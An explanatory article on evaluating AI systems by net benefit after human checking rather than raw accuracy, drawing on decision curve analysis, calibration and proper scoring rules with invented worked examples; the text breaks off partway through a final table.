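# Evaluating AI systems by net benefit after human checking instead of accuracy

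## Why can the more accurate system be the worse one to use?

Most tests of AI systems report accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Evaluation by net benefit after human checking measures what the output is worth once a person has reviewed it, corrected some mistakes and missed others. Net benefit is a term from clinical epidemiology, the study of how well tests and treatments serve groups of patients. It means benefits minus harms, with both measured in the same unit. The two approaches can rank the same systems in opposite orders because accuracy leaves out the harm from mistakes the checker missed and the time spent checking.

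Developers usually compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks for still ranking AI systems in isolation and mostly rewarding confident, definitive answers. But in much ordinary use, a person can check the answer before it has consequences. A lawyer is supposed to read the draft before filing it, and a programmer is supposed to read the code before running it.

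### Terms

A system's confidence is the probability it states that its answer is right. The system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. To guide a reader, confidence also has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

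A system abstains when it gives no answer and leaves the case to a person. The checker is the person, or occasionally the program, that inspects an output before anyone uses it. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker detects. An escaped error is a wrong output that passes the check and gets used. If a checker detects 15 of 20 wrong outputs, the catch rate is 75% and five errors escape.

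### Two systems and a thousand drafts

Suppose a housing office has to draft 1,000 replies to tenants' letters and can use either of two systems. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts | 920 | 850 |
| Wrong drafts | 80 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 130 |
| Right, as a share of all tasks | 92% | 85% |
| Right, as a share of drafts produced | 92% | 97.7% |

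X leads by seven points when accuracy is measured over all tasks, but it falls behind when accuracy is measured only over the drafts each system produced. The second measure is no more reliable, because a system that drafted one easy letter correctly and abstained on the other 999 would score 100%.

The difference between the two systems' counts is more informative than either percentage. An office that moves from X to Y loses 70 right drafts and 60 wrong ones, so its staff must write 130 more letters by hand. If it stays with X, it receives 130 more drafts, of which, on balance, 60 are wrong, with nothing to mark which 60. If a wrong letter causes mild embarrassment and the staff have no spare hours, X is the better system. If a tenant can lose a hearing because of a wrong letter, Y can be worth more despite its lower accuracy.

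### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy omits, among other things, how bad each error is. A misspelt street name and a wrong court date both count as one wrong draft. *Decision Curve Analysis*, a guide from the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, explains that doctors have long had the same trouble with statistical scores for diagnostic models, because the usual measures ignore that missing a cancer is worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Accounting for severity does not automatically favour Y, since its 20 errors could be the 20 worst.

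Accuracy also doesn't measure how easy errors are to notice. Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, observes that AI systems are built to produce plausible output, so their errors tend to look reasonable. Asked for the capital of Illinois, a model might wrongly answer Chicago but would not answer Seattle. Similarly, a checker would reject a garbled letter at a glance but might send a fluent one with the wrong date. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court rulings against defendants who had not responded caught most of the AI's mistakes but relied on some of the rest. If the office's checker caught the same share of errors from both systems, X would leave four times as many uncaught errors as Y. But the catch rates could differ, because the errors Y does make might be harder to spot.

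Somebody also has to find the errors. Finding X's 80 wrong drafts means reading all 1,000, unless something in the output shows where to look. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tried to measure this burden on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting fees from fund documents, using four models in several set-ups. In the plainest set-up, the models did the task without stating their confidence. They got 96.2% of the scored items right, but a reviewer would have had to inspect everything because there was nothing to sort by. In a second set-up, the models had to cite the source passage, state a confidence, and decline where the document held no answer. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.8%, but the share needing review fell to 49%.

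That result comes from one independent researcher and a modest sample, and the 49% was calculated from scored outputs rather than measured in a trial with human reviewers. At most 1% of items were allowed to stay wrong, and 3 of the 20 configurations in the second set-up exceeded that limit. Stated confidence can also be nearly useless. When the models summarised real public filings, Ahuja scored them at 96.4% accuracy. But their confidence separated right items from wrong ones at only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, so a reviewer who used it to decide what to skip would have chosen more or less at random.

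The last omission is what happens to the cases on which a system abstains. Either a clerk writes Y's 130 letters, at a cost and with some errors, or nobody does and the tenants wait. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) quantify this kind of handover in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* Their simulated user either accepts an AI recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. In the main experiment, a correct decision earns one point, a mistake loses one, and solving a case alone loses half a point for effort. The user never errs when working alone. With these values, the user should accept a recommendation only when the AI's confidence is at least 75%. Below 75%, the AI's accuracy makes no difference because the user solves the case alone.

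A developer can therefore give up accuracy on the doubtful cases without lowering the team's score, and can raise the score if doing so makes the confident answers better or more numerous. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple classifier for the team's score instead of for accuracy. On an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, accuracy fell from about 86% to 69% while the points actually earned rose from 0.59 to 0.65 per case. On hospital records, where the task was to predict deaths, the same training raised the score expected from the classifier's probabilities but lowered the points earned from 0.80 to about 0.77. The experiments show that the most accurate system need not be the best one to work with. They don't show that less accurate systems are generally better, and they used equations in place of human users.

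### The model, the model with its checker, and the outcome

Much confusion about AI testing comes from treating three kinds of evaluation as one. In the housing office, an evaluator can test the model alone by counting right and wrong drafts. They can test the model together with its checker by looking at the letters sent and the staff hours spent on them. They can also measure the outcomes for tenants, by finding out whether they turned up on the right day and got their repairs.

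In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) similarly divide safety testing into three layers: capability, human interaction, and systemic impact, which covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. They call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", because whether a capability does harm depends on who uses the system, for what, and in what circumstances. When they surveyed existing safety evaluations in October 2023, most tested capability. These layers fit the housing office example only loosely, since a tenant's missed hearing is neither an effect on the user nor a change in society, but the reason for separating them is the same.

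*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of medical advice, shows how far a system's accuracy on its own can differ from the accuracy people reach when using it. Three large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given ten written medical scenarios directly. Members of the public who worked through the same scenarios with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who could use a search engine or any other method they liked. Part of the loss came before any checking could start, because people often described only some of the symptoms. The rest is closer to a checking failure. Of the conditions the models suggested in conversation, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions people wrote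 down as their answers, so people did little to filter out wrong suggestions.

The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out a symptom the user hasn't mentioned. But neither scores on medical exam questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted how the real participants would do, and that warning about method should still apply to newer models.

A more accurate AI can even lower the combined accuracy of the AI and the worker using it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes mathematically one way this can happen. When the AI relies largely on the same evidence as the worker, a worker who treats its answer as an independent second opinion counts that evidence twice. A stronger AI gives the worker more evidence to double-count.

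In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI tool that read their notes and flagged problems. To assess the model alone, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice attached to the most serious alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. When clinicians checked that advice themselves, they followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases, and the panel thought their decision to follow or depart from it was justified in 28%. A catch rate does not measure this loss, which includes good advice rejected as well as bad advice accepted. Even so, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans than those without it.

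Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but not significantly. This result, which nobody could have predicted from the 92% figure, is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

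### Accuracy and usefulness in medicine

Medicine has kept these questions apart for decades because a diagnostic test helps only if its result changes what someone does and that change works. American radiologists already faced this problem in the 1970s, when hospitals were buying the first CT scanners and it was hard to tell whether the scans left patients any better off.

*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) presents the best-known scheme to come out of that debate, which has six levels. From lowest to highest, they are the technical quality of the image, the accuracy of the diagnosis that readers draw from it, changes in the physician's thinking, changes in the treatment plan, the patient's outcome, and costs and benefits to society. Success at a lower level is necessary for success higher up but does not guarantee it. An accuracy benchmark for AI stops at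 the second level.

An accurate test can fail at the higher levels for mundane reasons. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* mentions tests that a busy clinic cannot deliver quickly and well, and tests for conditions that have no effective treatment. Sometimes the higher levels go unstudied. *GSTP1 promoter hypermethylation in prostate cancer detection* reviews a chemical change in DNA that can help distinguish prostate cancer. The evidence that laboratories can measure this change is much stronger than the evidence that measuring it changes clinical decisions, and few studies have examined whether measuring it prevents unnecessary biopsies.

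*Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* also points out that a new test need not be more accurate than the old one to help patients, because it may be less invasive, suit more people, or allow urgent treatment to start earlier. Fryback and Thornbury's "necessary" therefore has to mean accurate enough, not more accurate than the alternative. Similarly, System Y is less accurate than its rival but may produce better results when people use it.

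The two questions also call for different studies, as *How to create PICO questions about diagnostic tests* explains to teachers of evidence-based medicine. Researchers can measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with who has the disease, but to learn whether using it does any good, they have to compare the health of people whose care included the test with that of people whose care did not. The analogy with AI is imperfect because a drafted letter is itself the product, while a test result is only information about a patient. But both do good or harm only after someone decides what to do with them.

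### No established benchmark

Net benefit after human checking combines three existing ideas. Net benefit comes from clinical epidemiology, catch rates come from studies of human inspectors, and the scoring of confidence and abstention comes from statistics and machine learning. No published work seems to combine all three, and no AI developer is known to report the result as a standard score.

Official testing has moved some way towards the second and third objects. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that put seven applications through model testing, deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and field testing with people. The pilot produced expert judgements and testers' impressions but did not weigh benefits against harms. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework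 for Evaluating AI Systems*, published as a draft in August 2026, sets out a method for organisations to design their own assessments rather than a fixed benchmark. One obstacle is that tests with real participants are slow and expensive, as Kulveit and colleagues concede. They would use cheap standalone tests for screening, then simulated users, and keep tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

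People also disagree about whether a single score is desirable. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) suggests that benchmarks could report the effort of verification alongside accuracy, but as "a reported, contestable profile rather than a scalar objective". The worry is reasonable, because a single number can hide the judgement about how many wasted hours equal one harmful letter. But the housing office has to choose X or Y, and in choosing it makes that judgement whether or not anyone writes it down. Publishing the counts, the catch rate and the hours next to the total would let a tenants' association recalculate the total with its own view of how much harm a missed hearing does.

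## What is net benefit, and how is a decision curve read?

Doctors make the same kind of choice as the housing office when they decide how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one cancer found. Clinical epidemiologists estimate this number indirectly, by asking how likely the disease would have to be before the doctor or patient would act. Someone who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not at 9%, has a threshold probability of 10%. At that risk, they consider having the biopsy and not having it equally good. Net benefit uses this threshold to convert harms into the same unit as benefits.

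### From a threshold to a formula

Suppose a biopsy does an amount of good B to a patient who has cancer, compared with leaving the cancer unfound. To a patient without cancer it does an amount of harm C, compared with leaving them alone. If the probability of cancer is p, the expected good is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. At the threshold probability, written pt, the two are equal:

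pt × B = (1 − pt) × C, and therefore C/B = pt/(1 − pt)

The right-hand side is the odds at the threshold. At a 10% threshold the odds are 1 to 9, so the harm of an unnecessary biopsy is one ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer. Nobody has to state B or C separately, in money or in years of life, because only their ratio matters.

Now suppose doctors test n patients and biopsy everyone who tests positive. The true positives (TP) are the patients with a positive result who have cancer, and the false positives (FP) are those with a positive result who don't. Compared with biopsying nobody, the total gain is TP × B − FP × C. Dividing by n gives the gain per patient, and dividing by B turns the unit into cancers found:

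Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) give essentially this derivation in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*. They state its assumption that every patient with the disease gains the same B from the intervention and every patient without the disease loses the same C, whatever their predicted risk. The formula has no separate terms for missed cancers or healthy patients correctly left alone because B and C already account for them. B, for example, is the difference between finding a cancer and missing it.

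The formula also assumes that people act on the result. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, concede that an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low, and they suggest that studies of actual practice can supplement the calculation. The assumption failed badly in the Kenyan trial, where clinicians seldom followed the AI's advice in full.

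Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced this way of comparing prediction models in 2006, in *Decision curve analysis: a novel method for evaluating prediction models*. The reasoning is much older. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, point out that Charles Sanders Peirce called the gain before division by B the "utility of the method" in 1884. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought threshold reasoning to medical readers in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, with a cost-benefit analysis of treatment decisions in 1975 and an article on the "threshold approach" in 1980. But a full decision analysis needs outside data on costs, harms and preferences. Vickers and Elkin wanted a method that needed only a range of thresholds and the data researchers already collect to test a model.

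### Two tests and a thousand patients

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a doctor can use either of two tests to choose whom to biopsy.

| | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Accuracy | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test A | 80 | 180 | 80% | 0.0705 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
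| Test B | 90 | 360 | 63% | 0.0711 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Biopsy everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.0526 | 0 | −0.125 |

At a threshold of 10%, test A scores 80/1,000 − (180/1,000 × 1/9), which is 0.080 − 0.020, or 0.060. The unit is true positives per patient, so test A is worth as much as a test that finds 60 cancers per 1,000 patients and causes no unnecessary biopsies. The score doesn't mean that 60 patients benefit, since many combinations of cancers found and unnecessary biopsies would give the same score.

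Test B finds 10 more cancers than test A but causes 180 more unnecessary biopsies, or 18 for each extra cancer. A doctor with a 5% threshold would accept up to 19, so B is slightly better. A doctor with a 10% threshold would accept only 9, so A is better.

Biopsying no one ranks highest on accuracy, although that policy misses every cancer. Accuracy equals (TP − FP)/n plus the share of patients who are healthy, which is the same for every policy. At a threshold of 50% the odds are 1, so net benefit is also (TP − FP)/n. Ranking policies by accuracy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit for someone who thinks an unnecessary biopsy is exactly as bad as a missed cancer. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, doubt that many men would see prostate cancer that way.

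### Reading the curve

A decision curve plots net benefit on the vertical axis against threshold probability on the horizontal axis, with a line for each policy. A reader picks a threshold they consider reasonable, and the policy with the highest line at that threshold is the best one.

Two of the lines show default strategies that need no test, "treat none" and "treat all". In this literature, "treat" covers any action, including a biopsy. The "treat none" line is flat at zero. The "treat all" line starts at the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, and falls as the threshold rises because each false positive counts more heavily. It crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. A test has to beat both lines to be worth using, since a doctor can follow either default without it.

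In the invented example, biopsying everyone is best for thresholds below about 1.8%. Test B is best from there to about 5.3%, and test A is best from 5.3% to about 31%. Above that, biopsying no one is best. A single study can support four different policies, depending on how the people concerned weigh a missed cancer against a needless biopsy.

Tests that look good on their own often fail the comparison with "treat all". Vickers and colleagues' 2016 article gives an example of 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. Doctors would normally biopsy all of them and find 25 high-grade cancers. Using a new marker would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three of the cancers. At a 10% threshold, the net benefit is 0.164 with the marker and 0.167 with biopsying everyone, so using the marker is slightly worse. The marker is better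 only at thresholds above about 11%.

When the usual practice is to act on everyone, counting the interventions avoided is often clearer. Dividing the difference in net benefit by the odds at the threshold gives this number per patient. At a 10% threshold, the odds are 1 to 9 and test A's net benefit is 0.060 higher than that of biopsying everyone, so the result is 0.060 × 9 = 0.54. Using A is therefore as good as avoiding 540 unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 patients without missing any more cancers. A actually spares 720 healthy patients a biopsy and misses 20 cancers, but this threshold counts each missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary biopsies, so the misses offset 180 of the biopsies avoided.

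### An ovarian cancer model and the guidance for medical AI

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. This estimate helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a study of 894 women, 434 had malignant tumours. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX classified 414 of these women as high-risk, along with 164 women with benign tumours. Its net benefit was 0.44.

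By the same formula, advanced surgery for everyone scores 0.43. The small gap between this and ADNEX's score is equivalent to avoiding about 13 operations for every 100 women. ADNEX would spare 296 women with benign tumours the bigger operation, but it would miss 20 malignancies. If each miss counts as much as nine avoided operations, the net gain is 296 − 180 = 116 operations avoided.

The model also underestimated risk, since the women had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities and recalculated all their measures. Accuracy at the 10% threshold fell markedly, because the correction moved more women above the threshold and accuracy counts a needless operation as heavily as a missed cancer. Net benefit did not fall, but a developer who selected models by accuracy would have rejected the correction.

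Their paper reviews 32 performance measures against two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that on average no other probabilities can score better than the correct ones. It should also either measure only statistical performance or properly account for how serious the different errors are. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and 14 meet one. The F1 score, a popular measure in machine learning that leaves out true negatives, meets neither. Accuracy is not proper at any threshold other than 50%.

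The version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), still recommends reporting four things: a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. The guidance is written for models that give a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, so a chatbot's free-text answer would first need such a probability attached to it.

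### When the test itself does harm

The calculation so far assumes that testing places no burden on patients. If a test is expensive, painful or risky, everyone who takes it bears that burden, including those with a negative result. Vickers and colleagues account for this by subtracting a "test harm" from net benefit. To set it, they ask how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, and take the reciprocal. In their example, a doctor would order at most 30 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans to find one high-grade prostate cancer, so the test harm is 1/30, or 0.033.

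If test A needed such a scan and test B only a routine blood sample, A's score at the 10% threshold would drop from 0.060 to 0.027, making B the better test at 0.050. The time a person spends checking every AI output could be subtracted in the same way.

A less formal approach is to calculate how many patients must take the test for each intervention it avoids, then judge whether that number is acceptable. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* (2022) does this for a model that selects patients with chest pain for cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart. At a threshold of 15%, adding cholesterol to a model based on age and sex would avoid about one catheterization for every 300 patients tested. That seems reasonable for a cheap blood test that most patients have already had, but it would not be for an MRI scan.

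Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, object that test harm adds another subjective step and that the cost of a test may depend on local resources. They accept that the calculation is valuable but think it may be too much to ask of a study that only aims to validate a model. But leaving out test harm is the same as setting it to zero, which is certainly wrong for an invasive test.

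### Where thresholds come from

The usual way to choose the range of thresholds is to ask clinicians about cases at the extremes. Vickers and colleagues quote a urologist who would do no more than about 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%. Some of the urologist's colleagues might act at 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should go below 5%, partly because around 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%, so the study's curve needs to cover only thresholds from 5% to 20%.

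A threshold can also follow from the effect of a treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the threshold is a risk of 10%, where the drug prevents as many heart attacks as it causes side effects, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Sometimes an official body has already set the threshold. *Developing clinical prediction models* cites the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment for people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is at least 10%. Kerr and colleagues note that when everyone accepts one threshold, readers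 need only the net benefit at that threshold, not the whole curve.

Critics can fairly call the choice of threshold subjective. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%. The disagreement looks larger when these are expressed as exchange rates. A surgeon at 5% would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, while one at 40% would accept 1.5.

The defenders respond by plotting the whole range of thresholds. ADNEX beat both default strategies at every threshold between 5% and 40%, so the surgeons could agree to use it without agreeing on a threshold. The defenders also argue that someone with no idea of a threshold couldn't use a predicted risk of, say, 40%, because they wouldn't know whether it was high or low. Plotting the range works when one policy has the highest net benefit throughout. When the lines cross within the range, as they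 do for tests A and B, somebody still has to decide whose threshold to use, because the curve doesn't show that.

Researchers have often tried to avoid the judgement by choosing a cut-off from the data. A common method maximises the Youden index, which is the share of diseased patients the test catches plus the share of healthy patients it clears, minus one. This treats the two shares as equally important, which in effect sets the threshold at the prevalence of the disease. Rousson and Zumbrunn tried it on 30-year deaths from heart disease in 4,658 people. The best cut-off by the Youden index was about 31%, close to the 30% who died. For people whose own threshold was much different, using that cut-off gave a lower net benefit than treating everyone or no one. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* also concludes that nobody can calculate the best threshold from predictors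 and outcomes alone.

### Common misreadings

A common mistake is to use the finished curve to choose the threshold. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) gives the example of a cancer model that does better than both biopsying everyone and biopsying no one only at thresholds between 25% and 50%. Doctors typically biopsy at a risk of around 10%, where this model does worse than biopsying everyone, so they should not use it. The mistake would be to recommend the model with a threshold between 25% and 50% instead. Kerr and colleagues explain that the curve can't determine the threshold because the data behind it include predicted risks and outcomes, but not how unpleasant a biopsy is or how much early treatment helps.

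A related mistake is to read a point on the curve as the net benefit for only the patients who hold that threshold. Kerr and colleagues compare two models in a constructed population of two groups, where the models' overall curves nearly coincide. At a threshold of 40%, the models score 0.202 and 0.196 in the whole population. In the group that holds the 40% threshold, the first model scores 0.202 but the second scores only 0.143, because it assigns that group a different spread of risks. If old and young patients have different thresholds, each group needs its own curve.

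A model can also rank patients well without being useful, though readers tend to assume otherwise. Vickers and colleagues (2019) give the example of dividing all of a model's predictions by 10. The ranking stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it is 4% and go home. Real models make milder errors of the same kind. One model for prostate biopsies underestimated the risk of cancer, so it had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man with a raised PSA.

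The size of a net benefit can also be misleading, because it can never exceed the prevalence. A score of 0.06 is good where 10% of patients have the disease and poor where half do. Kerr and colleagues therefore prefer to divide by the prevalence, which makes the maximum 1. Test A would then score 0.6 at the 10% threshold. Van Calster and colleagues report the opposing view that how useful a test can be depends partly on how common the disease is. Both versions rank tests on the same patients the same way.

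A decision curve can also make a model look better than it is if its developers tested it on the same patients they used to build it. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues describe a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, a tenth of whom have the disease. This model would typically appear to rank a diseased patient above a healthy one about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Researchers often correct their ranking statistics for this effect but forget to correct the decision curve. Even so, Capogrosso and Vickers found in *A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors* that published studies generally interpreted their curves correctly.

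### Should a decision curve have confidence intervals?

Most medical statistics come with a confidence interval, which shows how far an estimate might be off by chance. Vickers and colleagues (2019) argue that decision curves mostly don't need one. They compare this to a person who must get home and has timed two bus routes, at 30 and 35 minutes on average. The person has to take one of them, so the sensible choice is the faster route, even if the difference is not statistically significant.

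Insisting on statistical significance can also set an impossible standard. Suppose the figures for tests A and B came from a real study, and everyone who tested positive on A also tested positive on B. At the 10% threshold, A's lead of 0.010 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.003 to 0.017, so the difference would be significant. At the 5% threshold, B's lead of 0.0005 would have an interval from about −0.006 to 0.007. If that lead stayed the same size, the study would need about 146,000 patients before the interval excluded zero. Doctors would have to use one of the tests in the meantime.

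The case for intervals is strongest when a new policy would replace an established one. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues themselves wrote in 2008 that clinicians might then reasonably want to be sure that the change was unlikely to make patients worse off. Cruz and Korthauer add that dropping the current standard of care too early can cause losses that patients and hospitals can't recover, so a cautious decision-maker may want more data first. They don't insist on this view, and people on either side can use their software. It updates prior beliefs with the data and reports the probability that a model beats both default strategies.

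It also calculates the expected value of perfect information, which is how much net benefit a decision-maker would gain, on average, by learning the true net benefit of every option before choosing. For the invented tests at the 5% threshold, with no earlier evidence, B has about a 56% chance of being better than A. Perfect information would be worth about 0.001, or one extra true positive per 1,000 patients. A clinic that sees 200 patients a year should choose B without waiting for more research. A national programme that tests a million people might fund another study, because 0.001 would then mean about 1,000 more cancers found. At the 10% threshold, A is almost certainly better, and more research on that question would be worth almost nothing.

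Researchers still disagree about whether decision curves should have confidence intervals. Van Calster and colleagues ask for intervals on other performance measures where possible but exempt measures of clinical utility, while the software that Kerr and colleagues released draws them on its decision curves. Both sides would let uncertainty influence whether to do more research, but they disagree about whether current practice should stay in place until the results come in. If switching is expensive or hard to undo, it is better to estimate that expense or difficulty and include it in the comparison. A significance test leaves it out, along with the number of patients waiting.

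## What if the cost of an error is not known in advance?

The reader of a decision curve has to choose the threshold. A urologist can name one, or at least a narrow range, but a company that releases an AI model cannot, because one customer may use the model to draft party invitations and another to draft court filings. The company can instead average the model's results over many possible costs of error. Calibration affects this average because people with different thresholds act on different stated probabilities, and each person is worse off if the probabilities near their own threshold are wrong.

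### Regret

The quantity to average is regret, the cost of a user's decisions minus the cost of the best possible ones. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, build it on a model of weather warnings from 1922. Suppose a market trader can cover a stall for £10, and a storm would do £100 of damage to an uncovered stall. The relative cost of acting, written c, is 10/100, or 0.1. A trader who covers the stall on a dry day has wasted £10. One who leaves it uncovered in a storm loses £100 but has saved the £10, so the avoidable loss is £90. As fractions of the £100, the two mistakes cost c and 1 − c. With FP false positives and FN false negatives (missed cases) among n decisions, the average regret is:

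R(c) = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n

The trader should cover the stall whenever the chance of a storm is above 10%, since the expected damage is then more than £10. So c is the threshold probability under another name, and regret converts directly into net benefit:

NB(c) = prevalence − R(c)/(1 − c)

The prevalence is the maximum net benefit, and the second term is the shortfall. The regret from one missed case is 1 − c, so dividing by 1 − c expresses the shortfall in true positives. Test A from the biopsy example missed 20 cancers and caused 180 unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 patients. At c = 0.1 its regret is 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.036, and the shortfall is 0.036/0.9 = 0.04. Subtracting this from the prevalence of 0.10 gives 0.06, the same net benefit as before.

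Accuracy corresponds to the special case c = 1/2, just as it matched net benefit at a 50% threshold. At c = 1/2, regret is half the error rate, so accuracy equals 1 − 2R(1/2).

### One score for every cost ratio

The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and also comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The score equals twice the average regret when all values of c from 0 to 1 are weighted equally.

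A single forecast shows why. Suppose the forecast is a 30% chance of a storm, and the market has many traders whose values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with c below 0.3 cover their stalls. If the day stays dry, each of them has wasted c, and the average over the whole market is 0.3²/2, or 0.045. If the storm comes, the traders who did not cover their stalls have each lost 1 − c, and the average is 0.7²/2, or 0.245. Doubling these gives 0.09 and 0.49, which are the squared errors of a 30% forecast on a dry day and a stormy one. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state the result, though their proof includes it. It makes no difference to rankings.)

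Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also an average of regret, but with weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), so a user with c = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with c = 0.5. In terms of exchange rates, log loss gives the range from 1:1 to 10:1 the same weight as the range from 10:1 to 100:1, while the Brier score gives the first range about five times the weight of the second.

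The choice of scoring rule can change which forecast scores better. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, considers a patient whose true risk is 10%. On average, a prediction of 0% gets a Brier score of 0.100 and a prediction of 25% gets 0.1125. Lower is better, so the Brier score favours the 0% prediction, which means the event is impossible. Log loss favours 25%, because a prediction of 0% earns an infinite penalty if the event occurs. A doctor who treats patients whose risk is above 5% would also prefer the 25% prediction, since only that one would lead to treatment.

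Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a squared error of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. If the score used absolute error instead, the expected errors would be 0.42 and 0.30, so exaggerating would improve the score. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) draws on Schervish's 1989 theorem that every proper score with zero loss for perfect predictions is a weighted average of regret over c, so choosing between proper scores means choosing how much weight to give each cost ratio.

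Net benefit at one threshold puts all the weight on a single value of c. It is only weakly proper, because a user with a 90% threshold acts the same way whether the stated confidence is 91% or 99%. To reward a system for stating the right one, the score must also cover users with thresholds between 91% and 99%.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the housing office now sends some drafts without reading them and has a clerk write the other letters by hand. It sorts 1,000 drafts by the system's stated confidence. These numbers are again invented.

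| Drafts | Stated confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 96% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% |
| 200 | 70% | 50% |

Each right draft saves the clerk one letter. The office considers a wrong letter as bad as writing nine extra ones, so it should send a draft only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. The office relies on the stated confidence and sends 800 drafts, of which 720 are right and 80 are wrong. The net benefit is 720 − 80 × 9 = 0, so the office is no better off than if it had written every letter by hand.

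If the stated confidence had matched the last column, the office would have sent only the first 500 drafts. Its net benefit would have been 480 − 20 × 9 = 300 letters, or 0.30 per draft. Instead, the office required a 90% chance of being right but accepted 300 drafts that had only an 80% chance. Accepting those drafts would suit an office that considers a wrong letter only four times as bad as writing one by hand.

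Offices with other thresholds lose different amounts:

| A wrong letter is as bad as writing | Threshold | Net benefit if calibrated | Net benefit if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 letters | 60% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 letters | 75% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
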